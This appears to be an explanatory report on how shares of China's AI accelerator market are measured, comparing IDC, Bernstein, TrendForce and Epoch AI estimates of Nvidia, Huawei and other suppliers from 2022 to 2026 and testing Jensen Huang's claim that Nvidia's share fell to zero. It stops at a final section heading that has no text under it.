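# Chinese chipmakers' and Nvidia's shares of China's AI chip market, 2022 to 2026

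## How shares of China's AI chip market are measured

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for training and running AI models. Most of the arithmetic involved is multiplying large tables of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands of multiplications at once. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data, and inference uses the finished model to answer a request. Data centres do both on servers that usually hold several accelerators. Each accelerator has its own high-bandwidth memory, made of stacked chips that supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle.

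Nvidia once supplied most of the accelerators in China, but US export controls now limit what it may sell there, and Chinese suppliers have taken much of the market. Published figures for Nvidia's share in 2025 and 2026 range from zero to more than half, partly because estimators disagree about how many chips were sold and partly because they count different things and divide them by different totals.

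### Suppliers and estimators

Nvidia, an American company, designs graphics processors (GPUs), and its AI GPUs lead the market in much of the world. AMD, its main American rival, sells the Instinct line. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms-equipment maker, designs the Ascend chips and is the largest Chinese supplier. Cambricon, a Beijing company spun out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2016, earns almost all its revenue from AI chips. Hygon sells both server processors and AI chips. T-Head is the chip design unit of Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, and Kunlunxin belongs to the search company Baidu. Several smaller Chinese firms, including MetaX, Iluvatar and Moore Threads, also sell AI chips.

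Most of the figures in circulation come from two firms, IDC and Bernstein. IDC is a market research firm that specialises in technology (The Decoder, *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*). Bernstein is an equity research and brokerage firm (ABC News, *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026), so it writes for investors and forecasts market shares as well as measuring them. For 2025, IDC put Nvidia's share at 55% and Bernstein at about 40%.

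Both firms sell their reports, and the public mostly learns the figures from journalists who have seen a copy. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), for instance, summarizes a Reuters story about an IDC report. Such accounts tend to omit definitions. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the same story, notes that IDC did not specify which products made up Nvidia's share, or whether they included the B200 and B300, advanced chips that US rules restrict.

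Chipmakers disclose little about how many chips they sell. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes its methods, usually estimates the number by dividing a company's revenue by an estimated price. For China, it looks mainly at the revenue Nvidia reports from models designed for that market, such as the H20, a chip weakened to meet US export limits. The result depends heavily on the price used. Reuters reported analysts' estimates that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024 for more than $12 billion. Epoch AI's price range for that year is $10,000 to $15,000, so $12 billion in revenue could mean anywhere from 800,000 to 1.2 million chips.

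### Three shares from one set of sales

A supplier's share can refer to chips, money or computing performance:

- **Unit share** = the supplier's accelerators shipped ÷ all accelerators shipped.
- **Revenue share** = the supplier's sales in money ÷ all sales in money.
- **Compute-weighted share** = (the supplier's accelerators × the performance of each) ÷ the same product summed over all suppliers.

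All three refer to one market and one period. The domestic share adds up the suppliers based in mainland China.

In a hypothetical market, customers buy 100 chips in a year. Sixty are foreign, cost $12,000 each and have a performance of 2. Forty are domestic, cost $8,000 each and have a performance of 1.

| Measure | Foreign | Domestic | Domestic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 60 | 40 | 40% |
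| Revenue | $720,000 | $320,000 | 31% |
| Computing performance | 120 | 40 | 25% |

Suppose an estimator classes 30 of the foreign chips as low-end and leaves them out. The domestic share of units rises from 40% (40 of 100) to 57% (40 of 70), even though domestic suppliers sold the same number of chips.

The prices in the example are close to real ones. Epoch AI uses about $11,400 for an H20 in 2025 and derives about $8,500 for Cambricon's main chip, the Siyuan 590. The performance figures are less realistic, because in China the foreign chip often has the weaker published specifications.

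Market share by compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates these by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* applies this method to the chips that Chinese buyers have acquired over the years. Its totals imply about 0.15 H100-equivalents for an H20 or a T-Head chip, 0.34 for Huawei's Ascend 910B and 0.77 for the Ascend 910C, so one 910C counts for about as much as five H20s. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese suppliers had sold about 2.4 million accelerators, and foreign suppliers had legally sold just under 2 million. The Chinese suppliers' share was 55% by units and 66% by compute.

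This is how Nvidia could lead IDC's count of cards for 2025 while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reported that Huawei had overtaken it as China's leading source of AI computing power. Epoch AI adds that rated operations may not reflect real-world performance. The H20, for example, has roughly 15% of the arithmetic power of the H200, Nvidia's full-strength chip of the same generation, but it has very fast memory, and inference often depends more on memory than on arithmetic. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 for serving models, and in the same article doubts whether Chinese chips deliver their promised specifications in practice. For both reasons, weighting shares by peak operations probably overstates Huawei's share somewhat relative to the H20's. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index for inference that also includes memory and communication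 between chips, and weights of that kind could produce different shares.

### What goes into the count

The choice of which products to count can affect measured market share as much as the formula. Epoch AI estimates from Cambricon's annual report that the company sold roughly 39,000 chips in 2024, of which about 25,000 were Siyuan 590s for data centres and 14,000 were small chips for edge devices (equipment outside the data centre). The small chips brought in around 471 yuan (some $65) each, so including them raises Cambricon's units by more than half but its revenue by about half a per cent. For Nvidia, Epoch AI leaves out the L40, a lower-grade data-centre card, and gaming GPUs, though some AI practitioners use them.

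Other estimators use narrower definitions. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) covers only "high-end" cloud accelerators and forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.123 million of them in 2026, up 136% from the year before. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, when IDC counted 1.65 million accelerator cards from Chinese vendors. The difference in definition probably explains much of the gap, but the two firms may also have different counts for the same chips. The full DIGITIMES report starts at $1,000.

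IDC also divides accelerators into GPUs and non-GPU chips, which are designed only for AI and include Huawei's Ascend. A share of the "GPU market" therefore excludes Huawei, Nvidia's largest Chinese competitor. Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that non-GPU chips outsold GPUs in China in the first half of 2026. Sales figures also depend on what counts as one chip. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, once put sales of Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100 and H200, at 6 million. Epoch AI counts 3 million, because each package contains two pieces of silicon and Huang counted the pieces.

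**Chips for a company's own use.** Alibaba and Baidu design chips and also run data centres, so some of their accelerators are never sold on the open market. These chips have no market price, which makes them hard to count in a revenue share. IDC lists the two companies' chip units, T-Head and Kunlunxin, alongside other suppliers. TrendForce, a Taipei research firm, counts chips designed by internet companies separately. Its forecast for 2026, reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026), gives domestic chip suppliers 56% of China's AI server market, internet companies' designs 23% and foreign suppliers 21%. The domestic share is therefore 56% if only the chip suppliers count as domestic, 79% if the internet companies' designs count too, and 73% if those designs are excluded from the market altogether.

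The domestic share normally counts chips from suppliers based in mainland China, regardless of who manufactures them. The US Commerce Department's estimate for Huawei in 2025 was 200,000 Ascend chips, a quarter of the roughly 800,000 that Epoch AI considers most likely. Epoch AI suspects that the department counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. Huawei had relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for the processor silicon in its Ascend chips and on imports for their memory.

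Market shares also depend on the period they cover. The US government halted sales of the H20 in April 2025, so a share for the first quarter of that year covers a time when Nvidia could sell the chip freely, while a share for that summer covers a time when official exports had paused. An annual figure combines the two. Half-year figures for 2026 are therefore better compared with the first half of 2025 than with the full year. Company fiscal years can also differ from calendar years. Nvidia's fiscal year 2025 ended on 26 January 2025, so nearly all of it fell in 2024, and Epoch AI has to interpolate to estimate sales for each calendar quarter.

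Market share can be measured by chips shipped or chips installed. Nvidia and its competitors record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server assembler rather than the company that will run the chips. The assembler then builds and delivers the server, and installation can take weeks or months more, as Epoch AI notes. A chip shipped in December may not be in use until spring. Production can also differ from sales. In 2025, Cambricon made 127,673 units and sold 117,436.

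**Smuggled chips.** Some Nvidia chips reach China in breach of the export controls, and their number is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses indictments and press investigations to estimate how many chips left legitimate supply chains, and reports from dealers to estimate how many were offered for sale in China. Its estimate for 2025 is about 280,000 chips, with a 90% range of 110,000 to 751,000. The range is wide largely because nobody knows what fraction of the smuggling is discovered. Customs records offer some support. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

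Leaving out smuggled chips could make a compute-weighted share badly wrong even where the unit share is about right. The estimated 280,000 smuggled chips are equal to about 7% of the roughly 4 million cards in IDC's count for 2025. But smugglers favour the strongest models, and Epoch AI puts the same chips at 480,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as the 530,000 it estimates for all of Huawei's Ascends that year.

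**Chips rented abroad.** Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips that never enter China. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes the Shanghai start-up INF Tech using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and Alibaba and ByteDance training models on Nvidia chips elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s. Such rentals were legal under US law as of May 2026, when Tan wrote.

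Counts of shipments to China exclude these chips, and Epoch AI assigns them to the cloud companies that own them. That is reasonable for measuring market share, since the buyer is a foreign company abroad, but less helpful for working out whose chips Chinese AI depends on. A B200 has about 2.5 times the performance of an H100, so Tencent's one contract covers about 37,500 H100-equivalents, compared with fewer than 29,000 for all the Siyuan 590s that Cambricon sold in 2025.

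### A year's sales and the chips already installed

The shares in the invented market were all shares of one year's sales. A supplier's share of all installed chips changes more slowly, because old chips stay in use. If customers buy another 100 chips the following year, all of them domestic, the domestic share of sales is 100%, but the domestic share of the 200 installed chips is only 70%. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's data-centre chips typically last between three and six years, so a supplier's chips can still do a large part of its customers' work in a year when it sells none.

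Estimates of the installed total are rougher than sales figures because they accumulate errors over several years, and ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have burnt out. Its central estimates, in H100-equivalents, are about 904,000 from Chinese suppliers, 460,000 bought legally from foreign suppliers, 452,000 smuggled and just over 1 million rented abroad. Chinese suppliers' share is 66% if only legal purchases are counted, half if smuggled chips are included, and 32% if rented chips are included as well.

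## IDC's and Bernstein's estimates for each supplier

IDC and Bernstein both show Nvidia losing market share to Huawei, but by different amounts. IDC puts Nvidia's share at 34% in the first half of 2026, while Bernstein forecasts 8% for the full year. IDC measures share by number of cards and Bernstein may measure it by value, but this difference in method explains less of the gap than one might expect.

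### IDC's count of cards

IDC's supplier figures became public through two Reuters stories. *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (Khaleej Times, 2026) carries the story on 2025. *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026) summarises the story on the first half of 2026 and includes the market total of 2.008 million, which TechNode leaves out. Neither article has supplier figures for 2022, 2023 or 2024, but 劉 gives enough growth rates to calculate some of the figures for the first half of 2025.

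The table is in thousands of cards, with market shares in brackets. Italics mark numbers calculated from IDC's percentages.

| Supplier | First half of 2025 | Full year 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | *1,210 (64%)* | 2,200 (55%) | 678 (34%) |
| Huawei | over 300 (*about 16%*) | 812 (20%) | 572 (28%) |
| T-Head | – | 265 (7%) | *140* (7%) |
| Cambricon | – | 116 (3%) | *100* (5%) |
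| Kunlunxin | – | 116 (3%) | *80* (4%) |
| Hygon | – | 83 (2%) | *60* (3%) |
| AMD | – | 160 (4%) | – |
| MetaX | – | 66 (2%) | – |
| Iluvatar | – | 49 (1%) | – |
| All others | – | 133 (3%) | *380 (19%)*, including AMD, MetaX and Iluvatar |
| Total | *1,900* | 4,000 | 2,008 |

The 2025 numbers for the smaller suppliers come from Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. The article's table lists TrendForce as its source, but its numbers match IDC's for every supplier that Reuters listed.

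Nvidia shipped about 1.21 million cards in the first half of 2025, or 64% of a market of about 1.9 million. These totals are calculated from shipments in the first half of 2026 and their year-on-year changes. Nvidia's shipments fell 44% to 678,000. GPU shipments from all suppliers fell 26%, from about 1.34 million to 991,000, while shipments of non-GPU accelerators grew by nearly 80%, from about 560,000 to 1.016 million.

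Subtracting the first half of 2025 from the full year leaves Nvidia with about 990,000 of 2.1 million cards in the second half, or 47%. Assuming IDC did not revise its 2025 figures between the two reports, Nvidia's share fell from 64% in the first half of 2025 to 47% in the second half and 34% in the first half of 2026. The 55% for 2025 is an average over a year in which its share was falling quickly.

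Huawei accounted for less than half of the increase in shipments by Nvidia's competitors. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 cards and Huawei's rose by less than 275,000. Shipments from all other suppliers combined rose by at least 360,000, to 758,000. Some of that growth was in GPUs. If all of Nvidia's cards are GPUs, other GPU makers' shipments rose from about 130,000 to 313,000, and Nvidia's share of GPU shipments fell from 90% to 68%.

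One of IDC's published percentages does not fit the rest. According to 劉, IDC credits Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon with 95% of non-GPU accelerators, or about 965,000 units. But adding Huawei's 572,000 units to the numbers implied by the other three firms' shares of the whole market gives about 893,000, and rounding could explain only about 30,000 of the difference. IDC may have based the 95% on a different count, or someone may have copied a number wrongly.

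IDC's estimate of the domestic share for the first half of 2026 is also uncertain, because accounts of its report give no figure for AMD. The five Chinese suppliers with published shares total 47%, and all suppliers except Nvidia total 66%. If AMD kept its 2025 share of 4%, the domestic share was about 62%, up from 41% for all of 2025.

### Huawei, T-Head and Cambricon

Huawei shipped about half of all Chinese cards in 2025, three times as many as T-Head. In the first half of 2026 it shipped 70% as many as in all of 2025. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* says Huawei will reach a 60% share in 2026, but this looks like a misreading of the Financial Times passage it quotes, which says Huawei's sales will rise by at least 60%.

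Cambricon has grown faster than Huawei by IDC's count. It tied with Kunlunxin for third place among Chinese vendors in 2025, then shipped around 100,000 cards in six months, compared with 116,000 in all of 2025. T-Head shipped about 140,000 in the same period, only slightly more than half its 2025 total. Cambricon's 2025 figure is one of the few that outsiders can check, since the company reported selling 117,436 units, within about 1% of IDC's number.

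Other estimators rank Cambricon second among Chinese suppliers. Deng reports that TrendForce names Huawei and Cambricon as the leading domestic chip suppliers, but TrendForce puts chips designed by internet companies in a separate category, so it does not rank T-Head against them. Bernstein expects Huawei to lead the whole market in 2026, followed by AMD and then Cambricon. If Bernstein measures revenue, that would favour Cambricon over T-Head, because the chips T-Head makes for Alibaba's own data centres have no market price.

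T-Head's lead over Cambricon is much smaller in computing power than in cards. Radar Digital points out that IDC's figures cover neither capacity nor revenue, but performance estimates from ChinaTalk and Epoch AI allow a rough conversion. At ChinaTalk's estimate of 0.15 H100-equivalents per chip, T-Head's 265,000 cards in 2025 come to about 40,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate for Cambricon's Siyuan 590s is under 29,000.

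If all 2.2 million of Nvidia's cards had been H20s, they would have equaled about 330,000 H100s by the same conversion, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 530,000 for Huawei. The comparison is rough because nobody outside IDC knows which Nvidia cards it counted.

### Bernstein's changing figure for 2025

On 5 December 2025, TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* reported that Bernstein put Nvidia's share at 66% for 2024 and 54% for 2025. For 2026, Bernstein forecast 8% for Nvidia, about 50% for Huawei and about 12% for AMD. That leaves about 30% for Cambricon and the other Chinese suppliers, which brings the domestic share to about 80%. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia China market share to drastically decrease from 66% to 8%*, which cites Nikkei's account of Bernstein's analysis, gives the same domestic share.

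Bernstein then revised its estimates for 2025. In January 2026, Li reported in *Huawei matches Nvidia in China's AI chip market* that Bernstein had the two companies level. In June, ABC News reported that Bernstein put Nvidia's 2025 share at about 40%, with Huawei's roughly equal, and repeated the 2026 forecasts of 8% for Nvidia and 50% for Huawei. The August article in Tom's Hardware gives the full revised series for Nvidia, which is 66% in 2024, 40% in 2025 and 8% in 2026.

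None of these accounts explains the drop from 54% to 40%, and neither do sales in the last weeks of the year. If Nvidia had held 54% through November and sold nothing in December, its share for the year would still have been about 50%, assuming the market was the same size each month. Either the 54% was an old forecast that Bernstein had not updated, or Bernstein changed what it counts. The forecast for 2026 did not change, although Nvidia now started from a much lower share.

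The news site Forkast reports an undated Bernstein forecast that the localisation rate, roughly the domestic share, will climb from 17% in 2023 to 55% by 2027, and that domestic production capacity will exceed demand by 2028. Unless the definitions differ, a forecast of 55% for 2027 is inconsistent with one of 80% for 2026, so the 55% forecast is probably older. If so, Bernstein has since raised its expectations for Chinese suppliers a great deal.

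The press reports also don't specify whether Bernstein measures market share by revenue or by units. Revenue would be a natural choice for a firm that advises investors.

### Whether 34% and 8% can both be right

If Bernstein measures revenue, Nvidia could have 34% of the cards and 8% of the revenue only if its average price were about a sixth of its competitors'. For every 1% of the cards, Nvidia would take 0.24% of the revenue (8 ÷ 34), and its competitors would take 1.39% (92 ÷ 66).

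Competitors' prices are roughly known. Epoch AI derives a price of about $8,500 for Cambricon's Siyuan 590. Wccftech puts Huawei's AI chip revenue at up to $12 billion in 2026, which would be about $10,500 a chip if Huawei ships as many chips in the second half of the year as in the first. A sixth of those prices is about $1,400 to $1,800.

Nvidia's data-centre chips cost far more than $1,800. Epoch AI puts the 2025 price of an H20 at about $11,400. Even the RTX6000D, a cheaper Nvidia card for running AI models in China, cost around 50,000 yuan (about $7,000), according to The Standard's *Nvidia's new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favour with major firms*. The same article reports that the RTX 5090, a gaming card that the US bars from China, sold on the grey market for less than half that price. Nvidia's average could approach $1,800 only if cheap gaming cards made up most of its sales.

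The two figures also cover different periods, six months for IDC's and a year for Bernstein's. IDC expects the market to grow 19% in 2026, to about 4.8 million cards. If Nvidia shipped nothing after June, its 678,000 cards would be 14% of the year's total. Bernstein's 8% would then be right only if Nvidia's prices were about half its competitors'.

However, IDC does not seem to expect such a collapse. It forecasts a 9% fall in GPU shipments for the year, after a 26% fall in the first half. For that to happen, second-half shipments would have to reach 1.2 million to 1.5 million GPUs, depending on how IDC classifies the smaller Chinese suppliers, up from 991,000 in the first half. Without Nvidia, the other GPU makers would have to nearly quadruple their shipments to reach even the lower figure.

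A simpler explanation is that the two firms count different Nvidia cards. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* relayed a Financial Times report that Chinese tech companies had bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards because they were short of AI computing power. A firm could reasonably count these cards because the buyers use them for AI, or exclude them because Nvidia does not sell them as data-centre chips. As 凤凰网 noted, IDC has not said which products its figure includes.

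Leaving out gaming and workstation cards would reconcile the estimates without any assumption about prices. If a million of Nvidia's 2.2 million cards in 2025 were of these types, removing them lowers its share from 55% to 40%, which is Bernstein's revised figure. For the first half of 2026, removing about 560,000 of the 678,000 gives 8%. The match does not prove that Bernstein left these cards out, and the Financial Times's figure of a million may not refer only to 2025. But this explanation is more plausible than one in which Nvidia sells at a sixth of its competitors' prices. It would also fit Tom's Hardware's statement in August that Nvidia officially shipped no new accelerators to Chinese customers in the first half of 2026.

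Whether an estimate counts workstation cards could matter even more in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, cites a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards at about $11,400 each. Commercial deliveries begin in 2027, so these cards cannot explain IDC's figure for 2026. Orders from all Chinese customers exceed 6 million, but one of Reuters' sources said buyers might receive only 5% to 10% of their orders. That would be 300,000 to 600,000 cards, or 6% to 13% of a market the size of IDC's forecast for 2026. The cards cost as much as an H20, so leaving them out would understate Nvidia's revenue as well as its unit sales.

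### Estimates for narrower markets

Other published figures for the domestic share in 2026 run from 30% to nearly 90%, but they describe different things.

| Estimator | What it measures | Domestic share |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Accelerator budgets of 60 executives' companies | 30% in mid-2026, 46% over the next 12 months |
| IDC | All accelerator cards, first half of 2026 | *between 47% and 66%* |
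| TrendForce, June | AI servers, 2026 | 79%, including internet companies' own designs |
| Bernstein | Not stated, 2026 | about 80% |
| TrendForce, August | High-end AI chips, 2026 | nearly 90% |

TrendForce's (2026) forecast of 90% applies only to high-end chips. Tom's Hardware dropped that qualification from its headline in August, which made the forecast appear to cover the entire market. The forecast also reflected TrendForce's judgement about what China could import. After checking with companies in the supply chain, the firm considered it highly uncertain that H200s would reach China, despite reports that Beijing might ease its restrictions. If H200s did arrive in large numbers, the domestic share of high-end chips would fall.

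TrendForce's 2025 figures for AI servers differ widely from IDC's. Deng gives TrendForce's shares as 34% for foreign suppliers, 46% for domestic chip suppliers and 20% for internet companies' designs. IDC puts Nvidia and AMD's combined share at 59% of cards, and that of Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin at under 10%. TrendForce probably counts far fewer Nvidia cards. Removing 1.5 million Nvidia cards from IDC's total would lower the foreign share to 34% and raise T-Head and Kunlunxin's combined share to about 15%.

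DIGITIMES, a Taipei publisher and research firm, also counts only high-end chips. Its *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* puts Huawei's share at more than 50%, apparently of the 2.123 million chips it forecasts for Chinese vendors in 2026. That would be at least 1.06 million chips, nearly twice the 572,000 that IDC counted for Huawei in six months. The two firms therefore seem to agree fairly well about Huawei in 2026 and to differ mainly about smaller suppliers and cheaper chips.

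DIGITIMES expects Chinese vendors to have only about 13% of the world market for high-end cloud accelerators in 2026, which implies a total market of about 16 million chips.

Growth forecasts differ even among firms that count only high-end chips. TrendForce expects Chinese shipments to rise by more than 83% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, while DIGITIMES expects a rise of 136%. If about 900,000 chips shipped in 2025, as DIGITIMES's forecast implies, the gap between those rates is almost half a million chips, about as many as Huawei shipped in the first half of the year.

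The lowest domestic share comes from a survey of buyers. *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia’s advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers* (Gao, 2026) reports that executives surveyed by Bloomberg Intelligence allocated 30% of their accelerator budgets to domestic products in mid-2026 and planned to allocate 46% over the next 12 months. The sample was small and drawn from software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies. It did not include internet companies, telecoms operators or government agencies, which 劉 lists as users of Chinese non-GPU chips. The survey suggests that ordinary businesses have been slower than those buyers to leave Nvidia, but it does not measure shares of the whole market.

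## Jensen Huang's claim that Nvidia fell from 95% to zero

Huang's "zero" is close to the truth for the data-centre accelerators that US rules let Nvidia sell to Chinese customers. Nvidia sold almost none of these between late April 2025 and April 2026. The figure is wrong for Nvidia's Chinese business as a whole, and by autumn 2026 it was wrong for the accelerators too. The 95% is harder to check because Huang has never said exactly what it measures.

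### Four versions of the claim

Huang was still Nvidia's chief executive each time he made the claim. He resigned on 12 November 2026, according to PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). He was also arguing for looser export controls. A higher starting share and a lower final one both help that argument by making the controls seem more damaging.

At the Computex trade show in Taipei in May 2025, Huang described a smaller fall in Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market, from 95% when Joe Biden took office in January 2021 to 50% at the time of the show (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*).

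Huang made the best-known version of the claim five months later, at an event held by the trading firm Citadel Securities. Caixin's *U.S. Export Ban Wipes Out Nvidia's China Market, CEO Says* (2025) dates the event to 6 October and the release of the remarks to 16 October. "We went from 95% market share to 0%," he said (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). He also described Nvidia as "100% out of China".

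Huang repeated the zero figure in an interview published on 30 April 2026 by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American initiative on long-term competitiveness, saying, "In China, we have now dropped to zero." The Tom's Hardware article *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China* interprets this as a claim about AI accelerators and says it covers only Nvidia's direct sales to Chinese customers.

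In an Associated Press interview carried by ABC News in June 2026, Huang again said that Nvidia had "about 95% market share" before the export controls shut it out.

### The 95% starting point

The 95% in Huang's versions of the claim could date from January 2021 or from some time before the first US controls on AI chips in 2022. He doesn't specify in any version whether he means a share of chips, money or computing power.

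95% looks high as a share of all AI chips sold in China. Press accounts of IDC's recent reports give no supplier shares for 2022, so the nearest comparison is Bernstein's estimate, reported by Forkast, that Chinese suppliers had about 17% of the market in 2023. That leaves at most 83% for Nvidia, AMD and other foreign suppliers combined. If Nvidia had 95% in 2022, the Chinese share must have more than tripled within a year, from 5% or less. The controls gave Chinese buyers a reason to switch, but that would have been a very fast increase.

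Huang's 95% figure is more plausible as a share of GPUs alone, which excludes Huawei's chips. IDC's numbers imply that Nvidia still had about 90% of GPU shipments in the first half of 2025, after more than two years of export controls, so it could easily have had 95% in 2021 or 2022. But Huang can't have meant GPUs alone every time, because the 50% he gave in May 2025 would then be far too low.

Huang may also have meant Nvidia's share of revenue or computing power. Before the export controls, Nvidia could sell its best chips in China, and a supplier of expensive, powerful chips has a larger share by either measure than by units sold. This would explain why his 95% figure is higher than Nvidia's unit share, although Huang has not said so.

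Huang's 50% figure is also lower than most independent estimates for the time. Bernstein put Nvidia's share at 66% for 2024, and IDC's figures imply 64% for the first half of 2025. IDC's figures for the second half imply 47%, which is close to Huang's number, so he may have been describing the market after the US halted H20 sales in April 2025.

Nvidia's share fell in these years while its sales in China grew. Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region* lists $5.79 billion in Chinese revenue for fiscal year 2023, which ended in January 2023, and $17.11 billion for fiscal year 2025. Those totals include gaming cards and other products, but they suggest that Nvidia at first lost share because the market grew faster than its sales, and only later because its sales fell.

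### Nvidia's revenue from China

Nvidia used to assign revenue to a country by billing address. In the autumn of 2025 it switched to the headquarters of its direct customers, those that buy from Nvidia itself. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports that Nvidia considers the new method more representative, but it describes the old one as based on shipping destination, not billing address. The figures by headquarters come from the *Segment Information* note in Nvidia's annual report. Both columns include Hong Kong.

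| Fiscal year ended | China revenue, older basis | China revenue, by headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | $5.79 billion | – |
| January 2024 | – | $12.33 billion |
| January 2025 | $17.11 billion | $25.05 billion |
| January 2026 | – | $19.68 billion |

The change of method added almost $8 billion to China's total for fiscal year 2025. Nvidia had previously assigned much of its revenue to places where the buyer was not based. Under the old method, Singapore alone accounted for $23.68 billion that year, but when revenue is counted by the buyer's headquarters, all countries except the US, Taiwan and China together account for only $4.37 billion.

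Nvidia's revenue from companies headquartered in China fell 21% in fiscal year 2026, the year in which Huang described Nvidia as entirely out of China. In the second half of that year, from late July 2025 to late January 2026, Chinese companies still bought about $6 billion of Nvidia products. In the following six months they bought $12.4 billion, only 9% less than a year earlier.

These sums don't refute Huang's claim, because they don't measure shipments of accelerators to China. A Chinese company may order chips for a data centre in Malaysia, and a Chinese server maker may sell its machines to foreign buyers. Nvidia warns that the end customer and the shipping destination may be in a different place from the direct customer's headquarters.

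These exceptions appear to be large, judging by Nvidia's other figures. Licensed accelerators made up less than $0.9 billion of the $12.4 billion in the six months to 26 July 2026. Gaming and workstation cards are unlikely to explain the rest. Nvidia's worldwide revenue from edge computing, which includes PCs, workstations, games consoles, robots and cars, was $13.6 billion in those months, and 85% of it would have had to come from Chinese companies. A good part of the money was therefore probably for other data-centre products, which could include networking equipment, weaker cards that US rules allow in China, and servers bound for other countries. Nvidia does not publish the split.

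### Sales of the H20 and H200

Nvidia's reports on Hopper, the chip generation that includes the H20 and the H200, are a better test of Huang's "zero" claim. Figures in italics are calculated from Nvidia's numbers.

| Quarter ended | Hopper sales to China | All revenue from companies based in China |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | $4.6 billion | $9.66 billion |
| 27 July 2025 | none | $3.99 billion |
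| 26 October 2025 | about $50 million | *$6.03 billion over two quarters* |
| 25 January 2026 | *about $10 million* | (included above) |
| 26 April 2026 | none | $4.55 billion |
| 26 July 2026 | *under $0.9 billion* | $7.88 billion |
| 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion | – |

The US licensed H20 sales again in August 2025, but Nvidia sold few. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said on the *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" in the quarter to October, and cited geopolitics and growing competition in China. H20 sales that quarter were $50 million, or about 4,400 chips at Epoch AI's price of about $11,400 each. IDC's figures imply a market of about a million cards a quarter at the time, so H20s gave Nvidia a share of under half a per cent, which Huang could fairly round to zero when he spoke at the Citadel event.

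Huang's claim was exactly right for the quarter that ended four days before the April 2026 interview appeared. Nvidia shipped no Hopper data-centre products to China in that quarter.

By mid-July, US Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler had disclosed that H200 deliveries to China had begun in very limited numbers, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). In the quarter to 26 July, Hopper shipments to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that these shipments reached $2.4 billion in the next quarter.

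The $2.4 billion was only about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter, but it was a large sum in the Chinese market. Wccftech put Huawei's AI chip revenue at up to $12 billion for 2026, or up to $3 billion a quarter on average, so Nvidia's licensed sales that autumn may have come close to Huawei's. If Huawei's $12 billion is half the market, as Bernstein forecast, Nvidia's Hopper sales up to October would be 10% to 14% of the year's total by value. Both inputs are rough, but the result is closer to Bernstein's 8% than to zero.

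The sales look smaller when counted in chips. At the H20's price, $2.4 billion would buy about 210,000 chips, and it would presumably buy fewer H200s, which are much more powerful. By comparison, IDC's forecast for 2026 implies that Chinese customers would receive about 1.4 million cards a quarter in the second half of the year.

On 17 November 2026 Kress, by then interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. Reuters reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia left the products out of its forecast for the following quarter.

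The forecast is weak evidence by itself. Nvidia had already assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China in November 2025, and it did so again in August 2026, during a quarter in which it sold $2.4 billion there. Kress's statement about shipments is much stronger evidence, and if the halt continues, Huang's figure of zero will again be accurate for Hopper chips.

### Why IDC still counts so many Nvidia cards

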